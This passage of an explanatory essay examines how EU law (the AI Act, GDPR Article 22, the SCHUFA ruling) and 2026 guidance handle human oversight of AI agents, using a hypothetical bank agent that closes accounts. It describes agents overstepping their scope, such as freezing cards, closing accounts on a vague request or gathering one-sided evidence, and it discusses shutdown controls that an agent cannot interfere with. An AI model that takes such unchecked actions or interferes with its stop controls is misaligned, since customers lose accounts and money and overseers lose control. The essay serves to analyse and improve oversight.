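A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. The organisation using it can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person misses 30% of false matches and they work independently, 9% will get past both. If the second person sees the first one's answer and goes along with it, the figure stays close to 30%. A false match in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum could get someone arrested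 or turned away at a border, but EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule in these areas if they consider it disproportionate.

### Separate duties for providers and deployers

The act divides oversight duties between a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys an agent from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The provider must build oversight tools into the system where feasible, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both.

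The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's own duties. The bank must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and notify the provider and the authorities. For many high-risk uses, it must tell people that the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

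*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that these duties are too light. According to the paper, a provider must design and explain oversight measures, but the deployer has no clear duty to implement them, even though the deployer is closest to what the agent does.

This reading is open to dispute. Deployers must follow the instructions, and Article 26 refers to their freedom to organise resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". If the instructions require an employee to approve every account closure, a bank that skipped that approval could hardly claim to have followed them. The criticism is stronger where the instructions are vague, because the duty to monitor also depends on them.

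Providers may also lack the information they need. Software companies often build their agents on another company's model, and they have to help users interpret the output and detect failures. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the act doesn't require model developers to disclose enough information for providers to do this.

### When the duties start and which agents they cover

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

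| Type of high-risk system | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under existing safety laws, such as medical devices, and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use on the start date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so a bank could install an agent in November 2027 and remain exempt for years. Developers often replace the model inside an agent, and the regulation doesn't specify whether that alone is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

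The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the act has no separate category for agents, but its definitions cover them. Most agents are not automatically high-risk. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent promoted for almost any task counts as high-risk if high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable and the company selling it doesn't consistently exclude them. Banning those uses in the terms of service isn't enough on its own. A customer that gives an ordinary agent a high-risk purpose can become responsible for the provider's duties. The law firm Arthur Cox points out in its summary of the draft that adding a human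 reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class.

Some systems that control machinery will fall outside the class. The July regulation narrows "safety component" to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and its preamble excludes those meant only to optimise performance. An AI system that chooses cooling set points only to save energy would probably not count as a safety component, even though a bad setting could overheat the servers.

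### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan is a standard example.

The right does not apply if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards.

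Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation can't avoid the article by having an employee click "approve" on every decision. The human involvement has to be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract.

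The court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty to explain. The ruling doesn't specify how often a lender has to follow a score to count as drawing on it "strongly".

The SCHUFA ruling sets a broader test than whether a system executes anything, because under it an agent that only makes recommendations can still be making decisions. *From Recommender to Actor*, a paper its author describes in *When the Machine Starts to Act*, proposes four criteria for when an AI output becomes an act: it can change something outside the system, the system chooses the means, the effects are hard to undo, and they matter to people or institutions. A credit score would probably fail the first, because it changes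 nothing until somebody uses it.

### One closed bank account

Suppose a bank's AI agent monitors personal accounts. It detects several unusual payments to a self-employed decorator, flags them as possible fraud, closes her account and sends her an email.

The AI Act's oversight rules would probably not cover an agent that closes a decorator's bank account because it suspects fraud. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. If the agent had closed the account because it judged that she couldn't repay her overdraft, the system would be high-risk, although she would lose her account in both cases.

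The GDPR would cover both cases, because closing the account ends her contract and nobody else was involved. The bank might argue that an exception applies. Even then, she would usually get a human review only after the closure, much like a user who appeals under the Digital Services Act, and her rent payment might fail in the meantime.

| How the account gets closed | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 |
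|---|---|---|
| The agent suspects fraud and acts alone | Probably doesn't apply | Applies |
| The agent thinks she is a poor credit risk and acts alone | Will apply | Applies |
| The agent suspects fraud, and an employee investigates and decides | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |
| The agent suspects fraud, and an employee approves without looking | Probably doesn't apply | Probably applies |
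| Another company's agent scores her fraud risk, and the bank nearly always follows the score | Probably doesn't apply | Probably applies to the score |

From the outside, the third case is hard to distinguish from the fourth because both can produce a high approval rate. The bank would need other evidence, such as how long employees spend on each review, which records they open and whether they catch mistakes.

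### Where the rules fit agents poorly

Both laws work best when a system produces one output that a person can examine, such as a score. An agent might label a payment suspicious, search the customer's messages for more evidence, freeze her card, cancel her standing orders, close the account and transfer the balance. If an employee has to approve only the closure, the agent will already have frozen the card by then, and its search may have gathered only evidence that supports the label. The SCHUFA ruling helps because the label could count as a decision if everything afterwards depends on it, but someone still has to find the labelling step in the log.

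The stop button is also less useful than it sounds, because stopping an agent partway through a task doesn't always leave things in a safe state. If an employee stops the agent after it has closed the account but before it has transferred the balance, the customer has neither an account nor her money. Gardhouse and colleagues add that an automatic shutdown works only if someone has predicted what should trigger it, and that a system can be rolled back only if there is a safe earlier state to return to. They also doubt that people can follow agents that work much faster than humans.

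Better design can solve part of this. The bank could make the agent prepare all the steps and then hold them for two days, like the delay Railway introduced after the PocketOS deletion, so that an employee could cancel the closure before it took effect. But in a real fraud the money might disappear within two days, so the bank would need to freeze some payments at once and let a person review the freeze quickly.

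Classifying systems by purpose causes a different problem. Suppose the bank sets up an agent to answer customers' questions and gives it the same account tools as its human staff. After a dispute about an insurance policy, a customer asks it to "cancel everything", and it closes his current account. The law may never have required the provider to design oversight for closures, because answering questions is not a high-risk purpose.

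*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that providers begin by listing every external action an agent can take, its data flows and the systems it connects to. Such a list would show, for example, that a customer support agent can close accounts. The paper also concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. That would exclude some agents, although a provider could avoid much of the problem by limiting the agent's tools and retesting it after each change.

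### Green's case against oversight rules

Even a rule that fits the system can fail if people can't do the checking it requires. Green (2021) argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 41 policies. He divides the policies into three approaches and finds a weakness in each.

Some policies, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, restrict solely automated decisions. Agencies can get around these restrictions with superficial human involvement. Other policies emphasise the official's freedom to overrule the algorithm, but research shows that people often follow bad recommendations and reject good ones. A third group requires meaningful human input, supported by training or explanations. These measures haven't reliably made people better at spotting an algorithm's mistakes, and explanations can make people trust the algorithm more even when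 it is wrong.

Green had tested some of this in a 2019 experiment with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. Participants predicted how likely criminal defendants were to get into further trouble if released before trial. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score still made less accurate predictions than the algorithm alone. They also couldn't judge how accurate their own predictions or the algorithm's were.

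Green argues that oversight rules can then make matters worse by legitimising a faulty system. An agency can defend a controversial tool by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. The Wisconsin Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2016 when it let judges consider a commercial risk score in sentencing, although its formula was secret, partly because they were free to disregard it. That freedom protects a defendant only if judges can recognise a bad score.

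Green's survey covers governments, but he has raised similar concerns about companies. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him as saying that the people who review Gmail account bans "are on a tight schedule". An employee who reviews 200 account closures in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

Green would replace individual oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes, such as having officials check individual cases, will work. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm.

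### Replies, and how to test oversight

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A reviewer can't look up the answer and often has little information that the algorithm lacks. JPL's engineers, by contrast, corrected Claude's Mars route using photographs that it hadn't seen. Social platforms reversed 30% of the decisions that EU users contested through their internal complaint systems. A complaint can bring in facts that nobody considered the first time; the decorator, for example, could send the bank her invoices. Green's evidence is therefore a weaker argument against a right to be heard after a decision than against routine human approval before it.

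A bank employee can also listen to the decorator, explain the closure and reopen the account, even if software would have been better at detecting the mistake. This is a good reason to give customers access to someone with the authority to do these things, but it doesn't show that an employee's approval makes the original decision safe.

Green's remedy has drawbacks too. Demanding proof for a new system but not for the existing process could keep a worse process in place. If hurried employees wrongly close 4% of the accounts they review and an agent with weak oversight would wrongly close 2%, customers are better off with the agent. A fair test would compare the new system, including its human oversight, with current practice. Democratic approval would also be hard to apply to a bank, which doesn't answer to voters, so a regulator would have to give approval instead.

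The case for requiring proof still holds despite these objections, because without proof nobody can tell whether human oversight works. Article 14 already provides a basis for this requirement by saying that people must be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well oversight works. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that the bank has a stop button and a trained employee, but only an experiment can show whether the employee would use the button in time.

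The bank could run a fairly simple experiment by mixing the cases of 200 innocent customers, wrongly marked for closure, into employees' normal work, with a safeguard so that no real account closes. If employees rejected 120 of these closures, their catch rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The bank would also have to count how many real fraudsters employees wrongly let off, because an employee who rejected every closure would have a catch rate of 100%. The planted cases should resemble mistakes the agent really makes, and employees shouldn't know when they're being tested.

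Small companies may struggle to pay for repeated experiments, and detecting rare errors would require much larger samples. Regulators could require experiments only for decisions that are hard to reverse and accept a checklist for the rest. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the standards for high-risk systems were due by the end of 2026. If those standards require only that oversight features exist, companies will have little reason to measure the features' effect.

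### Guidance written for agents in 2026

A May 2026 meeting involving AI companies, government institutes, academics and civil society produced the Singapore Consensus, which includes a companion report on managing agents. According to the report, people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long, complicated chains of actions. It recommends that people instead make decisions at chosen points, depending on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, alongside monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems.

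Human review is impossible for the thousands of small steps behind an agent's work, but it is possible for some important actions. A bank that closes 30 accounts a day could have an employee spend ten minutes reviewing each closure, for a total of five hours. The report allows for this, since it would place checkpoints at sensitive actions of this sort.

The report also recommends that developers relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability, which Utah plans to do with prescriptions. The report sets no threshold for reliability, and weak reviewers can make an agent look more reliable than it is. If employees catch only 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, 1,000 closures in which they find none would still be compatible with an error rate of 2.2%. A developer would need to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch before relying on their approvals, and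 start again if it changed the agent's model.

Article 14 seems to require the opposite. Oversight must be commensurate with a system's autonomy, so an agent that has earned more freedom would need more oversight. The bank could satisfy both approaches by replacing approvals with other forms of oversight. It could stop approving each closure but hold closures for a day, watch for unusual increases and review a random sample.

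The Singapore report is more specific than the AI Act about how to stop an agent. It recommends that shutdown controls work outside the agent's reasoning, so that the agent can't interfere with them. Summer Yue had no such control over her email agent from her phone. The report also makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary, because stopping the agent doesn't restore a deleted email or a closed account.

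The Australian Government has added a section on agents to the AI technical standard for its agencies. Under its criteria on tools, which focus on what an agent can access, agencies should choose tools that suit the agent's objectives and authorised scope. Suggested measures include granting only necessary access, with clear permissions and execution limits, and keeping an audit log that covers tool use and human oversight. An agency that followed this advice wouldn't give a support agent the power to close accounts. Restricting access in this way protects people even when no one is monitoring the agent, but it can't help when the agent's job is to close accounts.

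| Rule or guidance | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding now |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Adopted law, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems | Not binding; only the Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively |
| Singapore Consensus | Not binding |
| Australian criteria on agents' tools | Recommendations in their wording: agencies "should" follow them |

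Breaches of Article 22 of the GDPR can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The usual maximum for breaching the AI Act's high-risk duties will be €15 million or 3%. Until those duties start, a company in the EU that lets an agent close accounts mainly has to worry about the GDPR, which gives no protection when the account belongs to a company rather than a person.
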